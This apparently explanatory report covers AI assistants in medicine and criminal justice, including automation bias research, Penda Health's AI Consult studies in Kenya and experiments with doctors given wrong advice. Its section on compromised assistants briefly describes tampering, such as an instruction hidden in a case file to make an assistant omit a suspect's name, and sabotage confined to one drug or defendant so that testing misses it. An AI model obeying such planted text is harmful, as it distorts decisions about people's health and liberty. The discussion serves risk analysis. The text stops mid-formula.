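# AI assistants in healthcare and criminal justice and the risks of relying on them

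## What AI assistants do in medicine and criminal justice

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions, drafts documents or recommends actions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate written replies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known general assistants, and companies also sell specialised ones to hospitals, police forces and courts. Doctors, patients, police officers, lawyers and judges now use them for tasks where a mistake can harm someone's health or take away their freedom. Some argue that an assistant that makes a mistake, or that someone has tampered with, could do severe harm. Others reply that doctors and police officers make plenty of mistakes without assistants, and that many people who ask a chatbot about a symptom would otherwise have asked nobody.

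Both sectors used software to guide decisions before language models arrived, and the older kind is still common. A risk score is a number that a fixed statistical formula computes from a person's record to estimate the chance of an event such as rearrest. Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America* (2026), an entry in an Oxford atlas of AI in criminal justice, records that every US state uses some form of risk assessment in decisions about release before trial. A score takes a set list of facts and returns one number, and the same facts always give the same number. A researcher with access to the results can therefore run it on thousands of old cases and work out how often it was wrong, and for whom. (Defendants often cannot examine the formula themselves.)

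An assistant responds in prose to whatever a person types or uploads, and errors can appear anywhere in the response, such as a wrong dose, an omitted allergy or a court ruling that does not exist. A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact although nothing in its sources supports it. Developers reduce hallucinations by connecting the model to a library of trusted documents, but *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not eliminate them, because the search can miss the right document and the model can garble what the search finds.

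### Three roles

The first role, usually called decision support, is to advise a professional who makes the final decision. OpenEvidence, a service for US clinicians, searches medical journals and guidelines and answers questions in a few seconds, with links to the studies. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*, which relays reporting by NBC News, describes a doctor who used it to confirm that a suspected spinal fracture needed a CT scan rather than an X-ray.

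Assistants also draft records that other people rely on. Draft One, made by the police supplier Axon, uses the audio from an officer's body camera to write a first draft of the police report, which the officer must review and approve. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges may then read that report, so the assistant can affect decisions by people who never chose to use it.

In a few places, AI assistants act alone or nearly alone. The clearest example is Utah, where state-approved pilot programs let AI systems handle certain prescriptions without a doctor's visit.

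People check an assistant's output at a different point in each role. A doctor checks its advice before deciding, and a police officer checks the report it drafted before signing. When an assistant acts alone, any check may come only after the patient has received the drug. The roles also overlap. Doctors told NBC News that they use OpenEvidence both to weigh treatments and to write discharge notes, so one product advises on a decision and then writes the record of it.

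### How widely people use them

The American Medical Association (AMA) polled 1,692 doctors in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). It found that 72% reported using AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The AMA's headline figure of 81% also includes doctors who were unsure which tools their practice offers. The most common task was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 share. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis.

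A study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 examined how clinicians use the AI assistant OpenEvidence. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the number of US clinicians who used it in a given month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics and 73% of anaesthesiologists' queries fell outside anaesthesiology. Doctors in both specialties therefore used the assistant mostly for topics they know less well, where they are also less likely to spot a wrong answer.

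Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data. This probably matters little for a count of queries, but the count does not show whether the answers were right. The evidence on accuracy is limited and mixed. *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), a commentary in the Italian newspaper Avvenire, mentions a Mayo Clinic study that praised the service's accuracy on five cases, and notes that the clinic is an investor in the company. It also mentions a June paper in *Nature* that found the service performed worse than general-purpose models on clinical benchmarks.

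Patients use assistants in far larger numbers. OpenAI's count of people who ask ChatGPT about health passed 300 million a week in July 2026, up from 230 million in January (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*). In the United States, a late-2025 Gallup poll found that roughly a quarter of adults had used an AI tool for health information in the previous 30 days (AP, *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice*, 2026). A later poll by the health-research group KFF gave a figure of 29%, up from 17% two years earlier (TechTarget, *KFF*).

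Criminal justice has no comparable data. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a study by the research institute RAND, found that comprehensive data on adoption remain limited, and most of the evidence consists of named examples. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* reported in January 2026 that police departments from California to Hawaii were piloting tools that draft reports from body-camera audio. San Francisco was using one such tool, Draft One, for citations and lower-level cases. A start-up, Longeye, was working with 12 agencies to test a system that searches jail phone calls, interviews and police footage for passages a detective should hear. The US Department of Justice has disclosed 315 entries for AI uses, a 31% increase on 2024 according to the Blavatnik School, but that list covers AI of every kind. In England and Wales, Calder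 and colleagues identified 15 policing tasks that language models could take on within five years, some of them already in trials. Hertfordshire's police force, for instance, has tried a tool that drafts witness statements.

Courts are at an early stage of using AI assistants. The Blavatnik School describes a chatbot in Miami-Dade that helps people find forms and follow procedure, and a product called LearnedHand that writes bench memos, the summaries of the parties' arguments that a judge reads before a hearing. Prosecutors and defence lawyers use general assistants to summarise precedents and draft motions. In prisons and probation, the documented tools are mostly risk scores, such as PATTERN, which the federal prison service uses to track a prisoner's risk and eligibility for earned time. So assistants are used mostly at the start of the process, where officers make the records, while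 older formulas still dominate bail, sentencing and custody.

### Reliance and automation bias

Reliance means letting an assistant's output shape a decision or a record, and is neither good nor bad in itself. Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong, as when a doctor copies a wrong dose. Under-reliance is rejecting output that is right, such as a warning about that dose, and may harm the patient in the same way. Because doctors cannot be certain at the time whether the output is right, general advice to trust the assistant less will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

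People can also rely on AI assistants without trusting them, as many clinicians evidently do. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, and Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* summarises the resulting report. Of those surveyed, 49% used an AI tool at work, while 37% called such tools trustworthy. Among clinicians in the United States, 19% called them trustworthy.

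Psychologists found the same pattern in aviation in the 1990s and named it automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to miss what it misses, without checking independently. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the method in full.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Each student faced 100 such events. Half the students had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended which button to press, while the rest had only the instruments. The experimenters warned the aided students that the aid could fail but that the instruments were always right. The aid gave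 no prompt on six events, and on six others it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unprompted events, a response rate of 97%. Students with the aid missed 2.44, a response rate of 59%. (The discussion in the NASA report gives 65%, but the report's own averages work out to 59%.) Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), an account of the journal version, also gives miss rates of 41% with the aid and 3% without. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. Commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, were even more common. The aided students obeyed about 65% of the false prompts, even though the correct reading was on the screen in front of them.

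Students with the aid did better overall, getting an average of 88.67 of the 100 events right, compared with 83.68 for those without it. By Skitka's averages, on the 88 events where the aid worked, aided students were right about 94% of the time and unaided students about 82%. On the 12 events where it failed, aided students were right about 47% of the time and unaided students about 99%. If those rates held steady, aided students would get fewer events right than unaided students once the aid failed on more than roughly one event in five. This estimate treats all events as equally important. An aid that fails on the few events that matter most could do net harm at a much lower failure rate, even with a good average score.

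The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They guessed that it was about 81% reliable, when the actual figure was 94%, so too much faith in its accuracy doesn't explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka's team then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did telling students that they must verify every prompt or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under the normal training, but did not change omission errors. These results suggest that requiring people to review automated prompts may not make them do so.

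Professional pilots made a similar mistake in a related simulation. When a warning system falsely announced an engine fire, nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. Afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

How far this carries over to language models is uncertain. The main experiment tested students on a button-pressing task and scored them generously, counting any press, right or wrong, as noticing an unprompted event. Doctors and judges have more training and more to lose, but they seldom have an infallible gauge to check against. They would have to read the studies behind a paragraph of medical advice or watch the footage behind a police report.

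### Unreliable and compromised assistants

The experimenters had planted the aid's failures, but to the students they looked just like ordinary faults. The same is true for users of AI assistants, but the difference still matters. An assistant is unreliable if it makes errors that nobody intended, such as hallucinating a detail that a witness never gave and adding it to the witness's statement. It is compromised if somebody has deliberately altered its behaviour through its training data, its instructions or the material it reads, for example by hiding an instruction in a case file so that it leaves out a suspect's name.

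Testing is better at measuring ordinary errors than at detecting sabotage. Ordinary errors appear at some rate in a sample of past cases, so a hospital can estimate how often to expect them. A saboteur can confine the damage to one drug or one defendant, in which case a high average score gives little assurance. Commercial pressure falls somewhere between accident and sabotage. OpenEvidence relies on advertising and expects to earn between $400 million and $500 million from it this year. Avvenire's commentary stresses that nobody accuses advertisers of choosing treatments, but raises the concern that this income will eventually influence the product's priorities.

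### The case for severe harm and the reply

The argument that assistants could do severe harm in these two sectors rests on five premises.

1. The decisions affect life or liberty. More than half of the queries to OpenEvidence concern clinical decisions, and Warren and colleagues note that in criminal justice even minor errors can have serious consequences, because the systems act directly on people's freedom.
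2. Some of the decisions cannot be undone. An appeal court can quash a conviction but cannot give back the months in a cell, and a patient who was sent home with a heart attack may not get a second consultation.
3. The person affected often cannot see the assistant's part. Patients frequently do not know that their doctor consulted one, by NBC News's account. Warren and colleagues want courts to disclose any AI that informed a ruling, and defence lawyers to have full access to it.
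4. Later decisions build on the record. Calder and colleagues trace how this works in England and Wales: a model adds content to a witness statement, a weak case looks stronger, and prosecutors charge somebody whose case should have ended there. The damage can run the other way too. If the defence finds an invented detail in a sound statement, the witness loses credibility and a guilty person may go free.
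5. One product serves many institutions. A careless doctor harms that doctor's own patients, but a fault in an assistant with 700,000 clinicians on it recurs wherever the same question comes up. The most widely used case-management system for US prosecutors, PROSECUTORbyKarpel, claims more than 600 offices and now connects to AI features for handling evidence.

The fifth premise marks the biggest difference between assistants' errors and human errors, which tend to vary from one doctor or officer to the next. It would also give a saboteur a reason to tamper with an assistant. But all five premises concern how severe, how well hidden and how widespread an error would be. To conclude that severe harm is likely, one must also show that assistants err often enough and that the people who check them miss enough of the errors, and most of the disagreement is about these two points.

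Professionals make mistakes on their own, and some trials suggest that they make fewer with AI assistants. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), an overview of a Stanford-Harvard review of the field, reports that German radiologists who could consult an AI system found more breast cancers without raising more false alarms. It also reports that in Kenya, AI Consult, which checks clinicians' decisions in the background, reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. The same review found studies in which clinicians followed detectably wrong advice and did worse than they would have alone.

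Some people use chatbots because they face long waits for care or go without it. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* reports that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, ranked misuse of chatbots as the top health-technology hazard of 2026. It also cites a survey in which 38% of respondents faced long waits for an appointment. In the Gallup poll, about four in ten recent users of AI for health wanted help outside normal hours, and three in ten did not want to pay for a visit. The Decoder's *OpenAI reveals 600,000 weekly health queries from hospital deserts* quotes OpenAI's figure that seven in ten health questions from US users arrive outside office hours. If somebody has chest pain at two in the morning and no doctor to ring, the chatbot's answer should be compared with what they would have guessed without it.

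The argument that AI assistants help people who lack access to care is strong, but it applies to fewer people than the usage figures might suggest. In the KFF poll, 19% of those who used AI for health information cited the cost of care as a major reason, and 18% cited the lack of a regular doctor or an available appointment. About eight in ten US adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, so most users consult an assistant in addition to a doctor. People with nobody else to ask gain the most from a chatbot, but they also have no one to catch its mistakes.

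Police departments are short of staff, and Longeye's chief executive told Axios that about 70% of investigators lack the time to review all the digital evidence they collect. Longeye has a commercial interest in that figure, but unreviewed evidence does harm victims, as well as suspects whom a recording might clear. In medicine, the patient who consults a chatbot is also the one helped or harmed by its answer. When a police officer uses an assistant to finish a report in half the time, the department benefits, but a mistake mostly harms the person named in the report.

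## Decision support for clinicians in Kenya

The Kenyan result in Handler's overview comes from AI Consult, an assistant that Penda Health built into the electronic medical records of its clinics. Penda runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi and sees more than 1,000 patients a day. Clinical officers, who study for three years and then do a supervised internship, handle most visits, often with no senior colleague to ask. Researchers have evaluated AI Consult three times, first by reviewing old records and most recently in a randomised trial. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and, according to physicians who rated those notes, made fewer errors, but no study has yet shown that their patients did better.

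### How AI Consult works

The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button and chose the type of feedback. Responses ranged from a short summary to several paragraphs. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed the logs of 258,106 visits and interviewed staff. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but officers tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar. Because an officer who is confidently wrong will not ask for help, the researchers recommended a design that gives feedback automatically.

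The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it checks five parts of the record: the complaint and vital signs, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment. Whenever an officer finishes typing in one of these parts and moves on, the software sends the record of the visit so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Each part has its own written instructions, with examples of good and bad entries. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

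Green appears as a tick and requires no action. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the officer may open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on, though the officer can still leave the record unchanged. If the officer changes something, the model checks the entry again.

In one visit, an officer prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, although the stool test had found no parasites. The officer removed the prescription after receiving a red alert to stop the drug and focus on rehydration.

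The model receives only what the officer has typed, so it cannot account for signs the officer did not notice or record. Early tests also produced red alerts for many missing details of a patient's history. Asking for these details was reasonable, but collecting them all would have changed how the clinics work, and officers who see too many alerts start to ignore them. Penda therefore loosened the threshold so that missing details triggered fewer red alerts.

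### The review of 2024 records

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had used the first version of the system. The physicians compared the notes written before the advice, the advice and the final record.

The reviewers found hallucinations in 50 responses (3.4%). Some were misread abbreviations. For example, the model expanded "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". Actively harmful recommendations appeared in 115 responses (7.8%), usually because the recommended drug was unsuitable. At least 65 of these responses contained no hallucination that the reviewers noticed, so a clinician who checked only for invented facts would have missed most of the harmful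 advice.

Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of 115 cases and partly in 42, so it reached the final record in 67 cases (58%). Penda's quality team followed up these patients and found no resulting injury.

The clinicians' own notes were a larger source of risk. The reviewers saw a safety concern in the notes clinicians wrote before receiving any advice in 547 of the visits (37%), and the possible harm was severe or life-threatening in 137 of these. The assistant's advice led clinicians to remove the risk completely in 67 visits and partly in another 51. (The paper's abstract calls all 118 "fully mitigated", but its results give this split.) In another 362 visits, the assistant gave helpful guidance about a risky plan, but the clinician went ahead with the plan anyway.

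Agweyu and colleagues calculated that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Both percentages may reflect a habit of keeping the original plan rather than an attraction to harmful advice. In 62% of all visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the assistant. When the researchers audited the 37 cases that reviewers had marked as major safety concerns, most were omissions, such as the assistant endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician "adopts" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice about a bad plan requires a change. The audit covered only the major cases, so it is unclear how much of the gap this habit explains.

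The review had no comparison group, and clinicians may have asked for help mainly with harder cases. It also covered only the longest type of response, which accounted for 15% of the tool's use in Obong'o and colleagues' logs. The harm rate for the short summaries that most clinicians preferred could be higher or lower.

### The 2025 rollout

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the alerts they would have received. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups in their flow chart add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main study period, which began in March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors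 and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Those are relative reductions. The paper also reports that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. The same calculation for diagnostic errors gives a fall from roughly 35% to 29%. These rates are very high partly because the study defined an error broadly, as any score of 1 or 2 on a five-point scale. A drug that might cause minor, unnecessary harm was enough for a 2. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, warns that the unusually high starting rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. The physicians also disagreed a good deal about what counted as an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

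Another limitation is that the physicians rated notes without seeing the patients. By the end of the study, officers with the tool wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. If an officer had always asked feverish patients about travel but began writing down the answer only after an alert, the officer's score would go up without any change in the patient's care.

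OpenAI made the underlying model, paid for the research, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. Blinding the raters protects against favouritism in their scores, but researchers could still choose to score things that favour the AI. The paper reports its less flattering results, including no significant difference in how patients felt. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. About 60% of patients did not answer.

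The rollout also gave the first clear measurement of under-reliance. At the start, officers who could see the red alerts ended 35% to 40% of their visits with one unresolved, about the same as officers who could not see them. Treatment errors in that first month fell by only 4.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individual officers and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The gains in the main period therefore came from the tool and the management campaign together, and a clinic that only installed the software should probably expect smaller gains.

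Ranking officers in this way is also risky because it rewards them for clearing alerts, whether or not the alerts are right. The physicians found no treatment error in about a third of the visits where the final treatment alert was red, and found one in about a third of the visits where it was green. A green alert was therefore weak evidence that the treatment was sound, and an officer who stopped checking after seeing one would have made the same kind of omission error as Skitka's students.

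Penda's safety reports covered two deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose officer did not have the tool. The software was running in the background and produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but it did not show them to the officer. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose officer had the tool. Red alerts recommended oxygen and a new check of the child's breathing, but the software was not yet displaying alerts reliably, and Penda could not determine whether the officer saw them. The reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if the officers had received and followed the advice. They found no report in which the assistant's advice had created a new danger.

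### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that tested whether patients benefited from AI Consult. The trial ran at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and each patient belonged to the group of the officer who saw them. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the research.

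The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which group a patient was in.

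Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients analyzed in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because treatment failure was rare, the odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks, so 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures with the tool after adjustment. The interval runs from 45% fewer to 8% more, so the result is compatible with no effect.

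The raw percentages thus slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted figure favours the AI group. This can happen because the researchers randomised officers, not patients, and the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. For the Pipeline clinic, the shares were 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse for reasons unrelated to the tool.

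The table below shows how, using invented numbers. The tool cuts failures by a quarter at both clinics, but the AI group has twice as many patients at the clinic where failure is common.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 18 of 600 (3%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 7 of 700 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

The trial's adjusted estimate is the better one here because it allows for such differences between clinics and between individual officers. It favours the tool, as do the separate estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics, although each of those is very uncertain on its own. But the adjusted estimate does not show a benefit. The researchers put the effect at five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

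The results for documentation were much clearer. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Yet the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use, in incorrect malaria prescribing or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but they give some support to the suspicion that notes improved more than care did. (Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, against 4 cents for running the model.)

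### Red alerts that officers did not follow

The trial's physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how officers responded. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, together about 92%. They rated it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases (4.2%) and neutral in the remaining 40.

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified, counting both decisions to follow advice and decisions to reject it. Few of the unjustified decisions can have been cases of officers obeying bad alerts, because only 82 of the 1,000 alerts fell outside the two safe categories. At least 634 of the 716 therefore concerned advice that the panel considered safe. The main failure was almost certainly under-reliance, whereas experimenters who plant wrong advice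 are looking for over-reliance.

The panel may have been too hard on the officers. It judged from the record, while the officer saw the patient and might have known that a drug was out of stock or that the patient had refused a test. Officers also told Korom and colleagues that some alerts were wrong. One complaint was that the tool objected to injections even when the notes said that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. In the earlier interviews, staff had also complained of advice to use drugs that Kenya does not stock. After a few such errors, an officer may discount the next alert, even though it is more likely than not to be right. Some alerts also came too late to follow easily, because some officers wrote up the visit after sending the patient to the pharmacy, and others had already explained a plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back.

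Uptake may depend heavily on the assistant's design. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assistant at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after the model's feedback. They changed their prescribing for more than half of patients. This measures their willingness to change but does not show whether the new prescriptions were better.

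### Why patients did not measurably benefit

One reason is that most of these patients would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up by themselves. Diagnosing a cold more accurately changes very little beyond the patient's record. With failure at about 2%, even a perfect assistant could have helped only about one patient in 50 by this measure.

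The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. Penda already audited its officers and gave them feedback, so there was less room for improvement than at an ordinary clinic. Officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could swap ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. Many officers in the control group had probably used an earlier version as well. During the 2025 rollout, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests they had learned to avoid some mistakes. If those lessons lasted, they would have helped the control group too.

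A telephone call on day 14 also comes too early to detect the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes, which prevents harm years later. Patients' own judgments can favor worse care. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate drugs later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues take this to mean that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they wanted.

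These explanations are plausible, but they could also be offered if the tool did nothing for patients. It would take a larger trial to tell whether the tool helps them. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than four times as many patients under the same assumptions. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths, and they decided against extending theirs. The clinical reference service epocrates suggests that future trials may have to measure the process of care instead. Such trials would be cheaper, but in Kenya the process of care improved without a demonstrable gain for patients.

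The model is now several generations old, and a current one would probably give fewer wrong alerts. The first month of the 2025 rollout suggests that whether officers would act on more of the correct alerts depends at least as much on how the clinic is run as on the model.

The trial's safety result has the same limits. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went to hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from a 70% reduction with the tool to almost a doubling. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency treatment on arrival, for whom a good or bad alert might have mattered most. When researchers see no cases of a harm, a standard rule puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by the number of patients, which here is about 1 in 1,600. Penda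 handles 400,000 visits a year, so the tool could in theory cause or prevent some 250 serious injuries annually, and a trial of this size would probably not reveal it.

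## Experiments in which doctors receive wrong AI advice

The trial at Penda's clinics produced too few unsafe alerts to show how clinicians respond when an assistant is wrong. Experiments can test this more directly, because the researchers know which advice is wrong and sometimes write the errors themselves. In the most detailed experiment so far, when the assistant contradicted a correct answer, doctors abandoned it about a third of the time. Their overall accuracy still rose, because the assistant was usually right.

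### How models' medical advice goes wrong

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a standard test of how often advice from language models could harm a patient. The Stanford-led team took 100 questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists and changed details that might identify the patients. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action on a scale from 1 (severely harmful to take) to 9 (severely harmful to leave out).

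Advice contains an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of the drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors in its plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave weaker advice, recommending that she go ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication.

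In the 2026 version of the study, the systems gave advice with at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Recommending nothing would have produced such an error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, partly because of how the test works. In the 2025 version, omissions made up 77% of the models' severe errors and 64% of those made by a program that chose actions at random.

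These figures show what could go wrong if a doctor treated the advice as complete. They do not estimate how many patients would be harmed, because the automated grader often counted a step as missing when the advice implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway.

The 2025 version also compared the models with ten internists, who worked through 30 of the cases using the internet and medical references but no AI. On a safety score that weighted errors by severity, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the internists, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. Ten doctors are a small sample, but the spread suggests that whether an assistant is safer than a doctor depends heavily on the assistant.

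For the 2026 version, Wu's team ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for two cases with conventional references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI significantly improved the plans but, as at Penda's clinics, much of the useful advice went unused. Only 72 of the physicians exchanged messages with the supplied assistant, and they often left out appropriate steps that it had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the assistant did.

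Omissions in an AI assistant's advice are hard for doctors to catch. A doctor can look up a drug that the assistant recommends, but has nothing to look up if the assistant fails to mention a test. In most experiments on wrong advice, doctors see a wrong diagnosis or answer, so these experiments measure how well doctors resist errors that appear on the screen.

### Right and wrong answers overturned

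*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. The AI assistant in the study, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic could install on its own computers.

Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations and judged whether each cited passage supported it. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. The invitation did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

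Accuracy across the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Thirty-seven of the 46 physicians improved and one got worse. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the physicians judged CORA's advice, because their own answers already matched it in most cases. Chanda and colleagues therefore calculated two rates from the disagreements. The rate of adopting correct advice was 64.3%: physicians who were initially wrong switched to CORA's right answer in 110 of 171 cases. The rate of resisting wrong advice was 64.6%: physicians who were initially right kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases in which CORA was wrong.

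The physicians therefore gave up 17 right answers after CORA gave them wrong advice. In the other six of the 23 reversals, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, so these were presumably slips or second thoughts.

By the paper's counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, while the physicians scored 82.6% using their own judgement. They would have scored higher by copying every CORA answer, but they would also have lost all 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

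Physicians resisted a wrong answer 92% of the time when they thought no citation supported it, but only 34.8% of the time when they thought at least one did.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted right advice | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |
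| All disagreements | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 17 of 48 (35.4%) |

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to citations. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in a citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and physicians did not reliably notice when one failed to. When they thought a citation supported the advice, they followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice.

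The 34.8% is based on 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it, in which case the citation did not cause the change of mind. The physicians were also not supposed to consult textbooks or colleagues, as a doctor with doubts could in a clinic.

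### When help turns into harm

The two rates make it possible to estimate how bad an assistant would have to be before it did more harm than good. Consider only the disagreements in which either the doctor or the assistant is right. Let *W* be the number in which the doctor is wrong and the assistant right, and *R* the number in which the doctor is right and the assistant wrong. If doctors rely on the assistant as Chanda's physicians did, then:

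net gain in right answers = 0.643 × *W* − 0.354 × *R*

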